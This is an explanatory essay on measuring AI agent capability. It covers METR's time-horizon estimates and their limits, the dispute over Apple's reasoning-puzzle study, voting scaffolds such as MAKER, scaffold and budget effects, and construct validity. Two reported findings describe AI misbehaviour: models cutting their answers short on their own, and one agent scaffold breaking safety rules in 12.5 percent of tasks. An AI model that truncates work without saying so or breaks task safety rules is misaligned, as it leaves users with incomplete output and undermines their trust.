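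METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the uncertainty. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the data, allowing repeats, and fits a new curve each time. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the collection.

METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. By the same rule, a timetable with many gaps and no decoys would not count as one long task, because the agent can settle each slot separately.

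### Why the estimates became unreliable

In early 2026, METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the collection. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its success rate dropped.

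Barry shows that in this situation, more successes can lower a model's estimated horizon. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve makes failures on very short tasks extremely unlikely, so even a few of them flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

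A few tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. When Barry removed the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the removed tasks included a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had scored high. Those scores seemed legitimate. For most other models, the horizon changed by no more than 10 percent.

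Errors in the human times matter too. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, since an unusually high error is one way a task gets a long recorded time. One attempt to correct for this lowered the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

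On May 8, 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. This is a ceiling effect, and METR needed harder tasks to fix it because fitting a different curve would not help.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR added such tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on capabilities that could speed up AI research. The new collection includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

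Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. METR's first study, published in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019.

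A working week is longer than any task in the January collection, so METR could not have measured such a horizon without the new tasks. Part of any change between two versions can still come from the tasks. When METR moved to the January collection, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The old models had not changed, but METR had also switched to different testing software and measured fewer models. A tester who changes the tasks should therefore rerun some of the earlier agents rather than combine old and new scores in one trend line.

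The November update also tests judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results limit how far a reader can generalise from the horizon. A model that can finish a week of programming work may still be unable to design an experiment that an expert would want to run. Training may partly explain the difference, because developers can easily reward a model for code that passes a test, but not for choosing a good research question. However, such tasks are harder to place on a difficulty curve. People have to judge the results, and the hours a person needs to design an evaluation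 are not an obvious measure of how much judgement the design requires.

### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued in January 2026 that METR's chart gives almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One of his main objections is that the tasks are contrived. A program scores them, they involve no other agents, and few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. The other is that the human times come from a very small and biased sample.

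METR accepts much of the objection about realism. Witkin took his list of differences from METR's own paper, and METR warns in its guidance on the chart that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Agents did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR therefore says that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a professional does in eight hours. It compares the horizon to what a new employee or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in that time.

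Data from real research work support Witkin's concern about the size of the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If each figure is placed at the middle of its range, the logistic formula gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with METR's estimate of a working week. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents had a 79 percent success rate at monitoring training runs and 35 percent at launching them.

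In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and says that projections based on METR's chart are 33 times as long. Those projections extrapolate from a general index of AI capability and are not direct measurements by METR. The two measures also use different people, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR has in mind. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a roughly threefold gap, which messier tasks or stricter standards might explain.

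The objection about people can be partly tested by calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the chart with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by the typical difference between people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because METR averages only the successful times. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

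Multiplying every task length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing how fast it rises. Biased sampling would distort the trend only if the bias changed with task length, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Witkin's objection to the sample is therefore a good reason to distrust any particular estimate in hours, but a weaker reason to doubt that the horizon has grown quickly.

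### Where human time does not track difficulty

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's 228 tasks. They fitted an item response model in which each task has its own difficulty, and related that difficulty to human time with a flexible curve that cannot fall.

Difficulty for the models rose steadily with the time a task takes a person over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

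The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight-line version did, on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's original 95 percent interval. The estimates for the strongest models hardly changed, so the finding does little to weaken METR's recent figures.

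Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of how model ability has grown on these tasks, but the conversion of that ability to human time is less certain. The relationship between difficulty and human time may also flatten, or become unusually steep, for tasks longer than a day.

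The relationship can also be weak across the whole range of difficulty. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time a question takes a human had little correlation with whether models answered it correctly. The horizon then has no useful meaning, because a model that fails at an hour-long task might do just as badly at a one-minute task.

A tester with an adjustable environment can run the same check. For the timetable, the tester would estimate each instance's difficulty from the results of several agents, without using the number of gaps, and then plot the estimates against that number. If difficulty rises from 1 to 5 gaps but stays level from 5 to 10, an agent that improves from handling 5 gaps to handling 10 has gained very little. If instances with the same number of gaps vary widely in difficulty, something else, such as the quality of the decoys, accounts for much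 of the difficulty. The check needs agents of varied ability, because instances that every agent passes or every agent fails provide almost no information about how their difficulties differ.

### When progress seems to move to harder tasks

The Rasch model can also prevent a mistake in comparing generations of agents. Suppose an easy task has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4. Three successive agents have abilities of 0, 2 and 4:

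| Agent's ability | Success on the easy task | Success on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 88 percent | 12 percent |
| 4 | 98 percent | 50 percent |

Ability rises by two logits from each agent to the next, but success rates rise unevenly. From the first agent to the second, success rises by 38 points on the easy task and 10 on the hard one. From the second to the third, the gains are 10 and 38 points, because success on the easy task was already close to its ceiling and success on the hard one had moved off its floor. This pattern could be mistaken for a sign that developers had moved from improving basic skills to improving advanced ones.

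*CurveShift* (August 2026) found that a rise in a single ability explains most of the apparent shift of gains towards hard tasks. To show that a new agent has made special progress on hard tasks, researchers therefore need to compare success rates in logits or against the predictions of a statistical model that assumes only one ability. If success on hard tasks rises by more than such a model predicts, the agent may have gained an ability that mattered less on easy tasks, such as better memory for earlier steps.

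In OpenAI's internal figures, for example, success rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but in logits they are 1.0 and 1.3, so success improved slightly more on the longer tasks. A change in what researchers asked the agents to do could easily produce a difference of 0.3 logits, so this gap is weak evidence of a separate ability for long tasks.

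A drawback of logits is that one extra success can change them a great deal when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. With 25 attempts, going from 1 success to 2 raises the logit by 0.7, while going from 12 to 13 raises it by 0.16. Neither change is distinguishable from chance. If an agent has no successes at one difficulty level, its observed rate there has no finite value in logits, and the tester has to fit a model to all the levels together.

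### Slopes that come from pass/fail scoring

Because errors on single parts add up, a pass/fail curve can slope downwards while a graded score stays level. Suppose a task consists of several units that a verifier scores separately, such as fields in a form, and the agent gets each unit right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The verifier passes the task only if every unit is correct:

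| Scored units in the task | Tasks passed | Average share of units correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 | 59 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 | 12 percent | 90 percent |

The pass rate falls by about one logit when the number of units rises from 5 to 10, and by another 1.35 when it rises to 20. This slope is steeper than the 0.6 in the worked example. A tester who saw only the pass rates might conclude that the agent loses track of longer tasks, although its accuracy on each unit has not changed.

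*CLASHarness* (October 2026) reports this pattern in actual results. Pass rates fell sharply as the number of scored units per task increased, while average scores stayed nearly level.

The low pass rate can still be useful. If one wrong field makes a tax return invalid, the user needs to know that the agent produces a valid return only 12 percent of the time. But the fall in the pass rate doesn't by itself show that the agent works less accurately on longer tasks. Graded scores are better evidence of that, and they can also help separate agents at the top of a saturated benchmark. If the graded score falls along with the pass rate, the agent is doing worse on each part as well as having more parts to get right.

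Agents with the same average score can have very different pass rates. On ten tasks with ten scored units each, an agent that completes nine tasks perfectly and gets nothing right on the tenth has an average score of 90 percent. So does an agent that makes one error in every task, but the first agent passes 90 percent of the tasks and the second passes none. Plotting average score and pass rate against the number of scored units separates these cases, and it requires no extra data if the verifier already records the result for each unit.

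METR scores its tasks as pass or fail, so its slopes could include some of this effect. Longer programming tasks probably have more requirements, each of which gives the agent another chance to fail. METR's rule against joining unrelated problems reduces the effect but can't remove it, because a single project can still have many parts that all have to work. For the timetable, the tester can measure the share of slots filled correctly at each number of gaps. If that share stays level while the number of completed timetables falls, the fall isn't evidence that the agent plans less well.

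## Separating a limit of the agent from a limit of the test

When an agent's success rate falls to near zero, the agent may have reached the limit of its ability, or the test may have stopped it first. In Recursive Environment Scaling, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was still collecting records when it hit the cap of 50 turns. The difficulty curve looks the same in both cases, so the tester has to change the test conditions and see whether success still collapses at the same level of difficulty.

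### Six checks after a collapse

| Check | Result that points to the test | Result that points to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the instance can be solved | No solution exists, or none fits within the budget | A known solution works under the agent's own limits |
| Locate the first error | Every move is right until the budget runs out | The agent makes a wrong move long before any limit |
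| Raise the budget | Success rises | Success stays level although the agent uses the extra budget |
| Change the answer format | Success rises when the agent can give the same answer more briefly | The agent fails in every format |
| Allow tools | Success rises because a tool does work that the test is not about | The agent fails even with suitable tools |
| Change the scaffold | The same model succeeds in another scaffold | Very different scaffolds fail at about the same level |

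The first two checks need no new attempts by the agent, so the tester should start with them. A program can find the first error by replaying the attempt until a move breaks a rule or makes the goal unreachable. An early error rules out the possibility that the agent was doing well until it ran out of room, but the agent may still have hurried because it expected to run out.

The other four checks rerun the same instances, changing one condition at a time. If success rises with a larger budget, the original curve described the agent's performance under the smaller budget. If success doesn't rise, the tester has to look at how much of the budget the agent used, since an agent that stops after 20,000 tokens gains nothing from a higher cap.

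Formats and tools are harder to interpret because they can take over part of the task. If an agent has to fill a course timetable, letting it submit all its placements in one list only saves steps. But if it could also run a program that tries every combination of courses, the program would do the planning that the tester wanted to measure. Success would then show that the agent can get a timetable filled, but not that it can keep track of the whole timetable by itself.

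### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, made this problem widely known in June 2025. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles, each with a number *n* that sets its size. They chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks, partly because the models may have seen the questions in training.

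| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping, never moving backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* managers across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival manager unless the actor's own is there | 11 for *n* = 3, then roughly in line with *n* |
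| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly in line with *n* |

A model received the rules as text and had to return every move in one response. It had no tools and never saw the board change, so the study tested models rather than agents in the full sense. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Shojaee and colleagues kept only responses in the requested format, so their curves exclude formatting failures.

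Apple's researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning versions did better, and on large ones both scored zero. Shin (2025), a journal-club review also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, objects that Apple seems to have defined these three difficulty ranges from the models' own results. Without an independent measure of difficulty, the ranges describe how the models performed but don't explain why.

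Two other findings became just as controversial. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter close to the point of collapse, even though most were well below the token limit. The models also collapsed at about the same puzzle size when Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt as they did without it. Finding a method should take more work than following one, so the researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps.

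### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which is dated June 10, 2025 and known as the "Comment". The language model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.

One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the full list of moves needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Models also cut their answers short on purpose. In a replication Lawsen cites, one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But the collapse came at around 8 discs, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. The corrected version of the Comment concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they misjudged how many tokens they had.

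Lawsen's objection about River Crossing is correct. Apple originally tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These puzzles have no solution, and Apple counted every failure on them against the model. Lawsen adds that models scored zero for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model recognising this.

Lawsen also changed the answer format, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. They mostly succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable success rates. The models could evidently produce the method. But as Shojaee and colleagues point out, the training data probably contain standard programs for these puzzles. A model can write such a program from memory without tracking the discs' positions.

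Lawsen later called the Comment a joke filled with errors, The Decoder reports. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as explaining that it was meant as obvious satire, but that readers could not tell it from serious submissions. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus also points to multiple mathematical errors in the Comment. The corrected version acknowledges that the original wrongly assumed that models write out the full list of moves at every stage of their reasoning, and that it misstated its own figure for tokens per move.

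Neither mistake affects the point about impossible crossings, which anyone can verify. Shin first took the Comment for serious research and later published a correction, but still thinks it is fair to ask whether a model can't solve a puzzle or just stops when it could have continued. The Comment's origin doesn't justify dismissing all its claims, but it is a reason to check each one.

### Apple's replies

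Apple's group responded by revising its paper to drop Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The group explains in the revision that larger crossings need a boat that holds four, which changes the puzzle's structure, but never states plainly that the original instances had no solution.

The main reply to the argument about output limits is that the first error comes early. With 8 discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, or around move 50 according to another passage in the same paper. With 10 discs, it typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. By move 40, a model has written only about 400 tokens of its final list, so the limit can't have cut it off. An early error is weaker evidence against the idea that models save effort. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they tend to go straight to the final list without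 working through the intermediate positions, which could easily produce an early mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random slips caused the collapse. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, at 8 discs. With normal sampling it solved 18.2 percent of the 8-disc puzzles and collapsed at 9. Randomness in choosing tokens was therefore not the main cause, although the experiment doesn't rule out mistakes that the model makes consistently.

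Output length is even less likely to explain the failures on short puzzles. Models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Claude's first error came as early as move 4. They also failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves.

### Running the puzzles again

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues in Madrid (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*) repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Apple's prompts with small changes and made ten attempts at each setting.

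For Hanoi, splitting the task removed the output limit. The model wrote a fixed number of moves per request, and the next request continued from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 discs. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent, but a model limited only by the length of its answer should have done much better.

Another scaffold had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. It did worse, with trouble starting at 4 discs. In most attempts, the pair made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. A new scaffold can add new problems, so failure in a second scaffold doesn't confirm a limit of the agent unless that scaffold works on easier instances.

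The results for River Crossing were very different. On solvable instances, Gemini got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which takes about 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Apple used in its 11-move puzzle. The failure at 11 moves was therefore probably a weakness of the particular models Apple tested.

The hardest setting was five pairs with a boat for three. With four seats, two whole pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so no actor ever leaves their own manager and the rule about rivals never matters. Repeating this pattern works even for 100 pairs. With three seats the pairs have to split up, and at five pairs very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty when the boat size varies, because a puzzle with more pairs can be much easier.

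### What the position of the first error shows

Besides ruling out a token limit, the position of the first error can show whether single moves become less reliable as a puzzle grows. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 1 percent of the time in a puzzle of any size. Its first error then comes at move 100 on average with either 10 or 12 discs. With 8 discs, the average among failed attempts is about 79, because the solution ends at move 255. With a constant error rate, then, the first error would come earlier in a larger puzzle only by chance.

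Apple reports such a reversal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10 discs. The significance of this depends on whether the figures are averages. At a constant error rate of 1 percent per move, 39 percent of attempts fail within the first 50 moves and 37 percent get past move 100, so the result would be unremarkable if it came from one attempt at each size. If the figures are averages over 25 attempts each, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 percent of the time. In the paper's appendix, Apple says only that models "sometimes" behave this way.

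Success rates are stronger evidence against a constant error rate per move. Claude almost always solved the 5-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves. If a model solved that puzzle 95 percent of the time and had the same error rate per move on the 8-disc puzzle, it would solve the larger puzzle 66 percent of the time. Claude's success rate on the 8-disc puzzle was close to zero.

Errors come sooner with 12 discs than with 10. The growing record of earlier moves can't explain this, because at move 50 the record is equally long in both cases. A change in the agent's approach could explain it, and the shorter chains of thought beyond the point of collapse suggest such a change.

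A tester can plot where the first error occurs in each of many attempts. First errors that occur at a steady rate suggest random slips, while a cluster at one move suggests that the move is hard for the model. If they cluster at the same number of tokens, whatever the move, the likely cause is the token budget or the length of the text. However, the simulator can record an error too late. In Checker Jumping, pieces can't move backwards, so a legal move can make the puzzle unsolvable well before the model has to break a rule.

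### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a different scaffold, MAKER, had solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

MAKER makes fresh calls to the model for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they are wrong more often. Each remaining answer counts as a vote, and MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

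If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree with each other, the first answer to lead by *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99.9 percent and *k* at 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the system completes a million moves without an error 99.9 percent of the time. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 10,000 moves. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they were not entirely independent, since one move needed 18 rounds before the vote was decisive.

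Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often several models got a single move wrong. The error rate hardly changed as they added discs, so a move handled on its own is about as hard in a large Hanoi puzzle as in a small one. Apple tested different models, but the comparison suggests that much of those models' difficulty came from producing all the moves in one response.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025) had already linked such execution failures to the growing record of earlier turns and to the mistakes in it. MAKER avoids both problems because no call includes the earlier reasoning. But planted mistakes did not worsen the performance of models that reason before answering, so earlier mistakes probably don't explain why the reasoning models Apple tested collapsed.

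MAKER's designers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so its success doesn't show that a model can work out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The Madrid group had also split the puzzle into stages, but without voting, and Gemini failed, so splitting a task is evidently not enough by itself.

### Moves that one model keeps getting wrong

In *LEAD* (March 2026), Pushkin and Abbé returned to Hanoi and Checker Jumping with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort. They put the best strategy in the prompt and allowed no tools. The models generally did better when asked for one move per call than when asked for the whole solution.

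In Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on any move, low enough for voting to correct. In Checker Jumping, it almost always got most moves right, but on larger boards it got a few wrong more than half the time. If the wrong answers agree, voting makes an error on such a move more likely, because the most common answer is wrong. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined several of these plans. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 50 attempts.

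| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

A tester who used voting and stopped at 15 checkers would have reported a collapse, but the same system solved the next size 96 percent of the time. A few hard moves caused the failure at 15, not the length of the solution. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard. When the success rate drops to zero, testing at least two harder levels can show whether it recovers.

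The models Apple tested failed Checker Jumping puzzles that take 24 moves to solve, while GPT-5.2 could complete one that takes 323. Much of that gain came from the scaffold and the supplied strategy. The results probably understate what leading models can do in late 2026, since GPT-5.2 ran at low effort and stronger models have replaced it.

### Budgets and scaffolds on ordinary agent tasks

Scaffolds also affect results on the tasks that people build agents for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, using the same models. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

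The best scaffold can also depend on the model. On a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. A comparison that puts every model in the same scaffold may therefore still favor one of them.

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the scaffold's effect by running one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in nine scaffolds on 1,040 generated tasks that involve email and other simulated services. A bare loop that only calls tools scored 53.3 out of 100, and the best scaffold scored 69.0, a gap of 15.7 points. In a separate comparison of eight models, the best and worst were 15.2 points apart, so the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. One full scaffold, PicoClaw, scored 53.2, slightly below the bare loop, although Li and colleagues write that every full scaffold beat it. The best scaffold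 broke safety rules in 12.5 percent of tasks, compared with 4.6 percent for the bare loop.

The effect of a larger budget is less consistent. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy or left it unchanged in 21 of 36 comparisons. For Anthropic's models, which account for most of those comparisons, high effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about large increases. The UK AI Security Institute has found that agents get further in multi-step tasks with larger token budgets. A tester who wants to rule out the budget as the cause of a collapse should therefore raise it to several times its original size.

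Faults in the environment or scaffold can cause failures that no budget would fix. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of runs on three benchmarks. In about 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. On one benchmark, the task instructions were to leave the answer blank if the information couldn't be found, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents then gave their explanation as the answer and lost points. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to run into such faults, which can make its success rate fall faster as tasks get longer.

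### Which claims survive

Apple correctly observed that the accuracy of early 2025 reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around 8 discs when they had to write out every move. Neither the token limit nor random sampling explains this collapse. But it doesn't reveal a fundamental barrier to reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved river-crossing puzzles that the models Apple tested could not, and better scaffolds let even small models go far beyond the supposed limit.

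The finding that an algorithm in the prompt didn't help is weaker than it looks. Shin notes that the prompt told models they "can" use the algorithm, not that they must. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was also a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so models following it still had to do the search rather than carry out a known list of steps. The Hanoi algorithm does specify every move, so the Hanoi result is better evidence that models had trouble executing a long procedure in one response.

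The shrinking chains of thought are probably real, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw token use per request fall in the same way, but it is unclear what they mean. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, who wrote *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, considers it good judgement for a model to avoid writing out thousands of error-prone moves. Apple's group interprets the shrinking as a limit on how reasoning scales. Neither Apple nor Lawsen tested whether accuracy recovers when models are made to keep reasoning on large puzzles.

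The critics are right about River Crossing with six or more pairs. Their claim that output limits caused the Hanoi collapse is wrong about the hard token limit, but models may still have shortened their work even when the limit did not force them to. The 15-disc programs show that models could solve Hanoi with a tool, which is what matters to someone who will give an agent a code interpreter. Chan similarly asks why anyone should judge the model without its scaffold. But the accuracy of the model's own steps still matters for work that no program can do, such as following changing instructions through a long conversation, and a program that prints Hanoi moves is not evidence of that accuracy.

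## Checking whether the result is about the capability or the task

Suppose the timetable agent still collapses at 15 gaps after the tester has raised the budget, changed the answer format and tried other scaffolds. The tester has found something the agent can't do, but the failure may be specific to this timetable, and most people who read the curve will want to know about planning in general.

Every instance comes from the same program, so any oddity in that program affects all of them, and running more instances only measures its effect more precisely. Raising the difficulty can increase that effect. For example, an agent might plan perfectly but misread the timetable's yes-or-no check at 4 percent of the gaps. If one misreading ruins the attempt, the agent completes 82 percent of timetables with 5 gaps, 54 percent of those with 15 and 42 percent of those with 21. Scores fall smoothly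 as difficulty rises, just as they might if the agent's planning were limited. The misread check is a task idiosyncrasy, a feature of one task that affects scores but has nothing to do with the capability being tested. A tester who has only the timetable task can't rule one out.

### What counts as evidence

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. They look for evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity). Its scores should agree with other tests of the same capability (convergent validity), agree less with tests of different capabilities (discriminant validity), and predict outcomes outside the test (predictive validity).

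*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should converge to some degree. The simplest mathematical version of this idea is a latent factor model, in which a capability that nobody observes directly influences the scores on several tests. For an agent in one environment, it amounts to:

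score = *λ* × capability + idiosyncrasy + chance

Here *λ* is how strongly the score depends on the capability. Suppose capability accounts for 50 percent of the variation in scores between agents, idiosyncrasy for 40 percent and chance for 10 percent. If a second environment has the same proportions but unrelated idiosyncrasies, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.5. Unlimited attempts would remove the variation due to chance, but would raise the correlation to only 0.56. If both environments used the same confusing check, however, their scores would agree partly because of the check rather than the capability.

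A high correlation between two tests meant to measure the same capability also means little by itself, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. If scores on the timetable task correlate at 0.90 with another planning test and at 0.88 with a trivia quiz, the timetable scores may reflect only how good each model is overall. For evidence that the task measures planning, the tester needs its scores to correlate clearly more strongly with a planning test than with the quiz.

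Benchmark designers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted arguments about the design as evidence. Fewer, 35.2 percent, compared the benchmark with others for similar capabilities, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it covers few of the agent tests in use now.

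### Change the surface and keep the structure

The easiest check is to change a task's names, story and layout while keeping every rule. In the timetable task, the tester could replace the course titles with meaningless codes and rerun the same instances. If success at 15 gaps fell from 60 to 20 percent, the original curve would have depended on familiar titles as well as planning, which would count against the test.

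AgentCE-Bench already does part of this by covering six domains. Bean and colleagues note that models scored significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably because the models had seen the original questions in training.

The opposite check also helps: changing one rule while keeping the task's appearance the same. If the agent keeps following the old rule, it is probably recalling a familiar task rather than working out this one.

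Changing how a task is presented can also change the abilities it requires. If a maze is described in words instead of shown as a picture, the agent no longer has to interpret an image, but it may need more memory. When scores change, the tester has to check whether the task's underlying structure stayed the same.

### Build a second environment

A stronger check is to use another environment that requires the same capability but has as little else as possible in common with the first. To test whether timetable decoys measure attention to the whole plan, a tester could have agents choose suppliers for a machine's parts. Each part would meet its own specification, but some combinations would exceed the machine's weight limit or arrive too late. The tools, observations and scoring should differ from those in the timetable task, and preferably different people should design the new environment.

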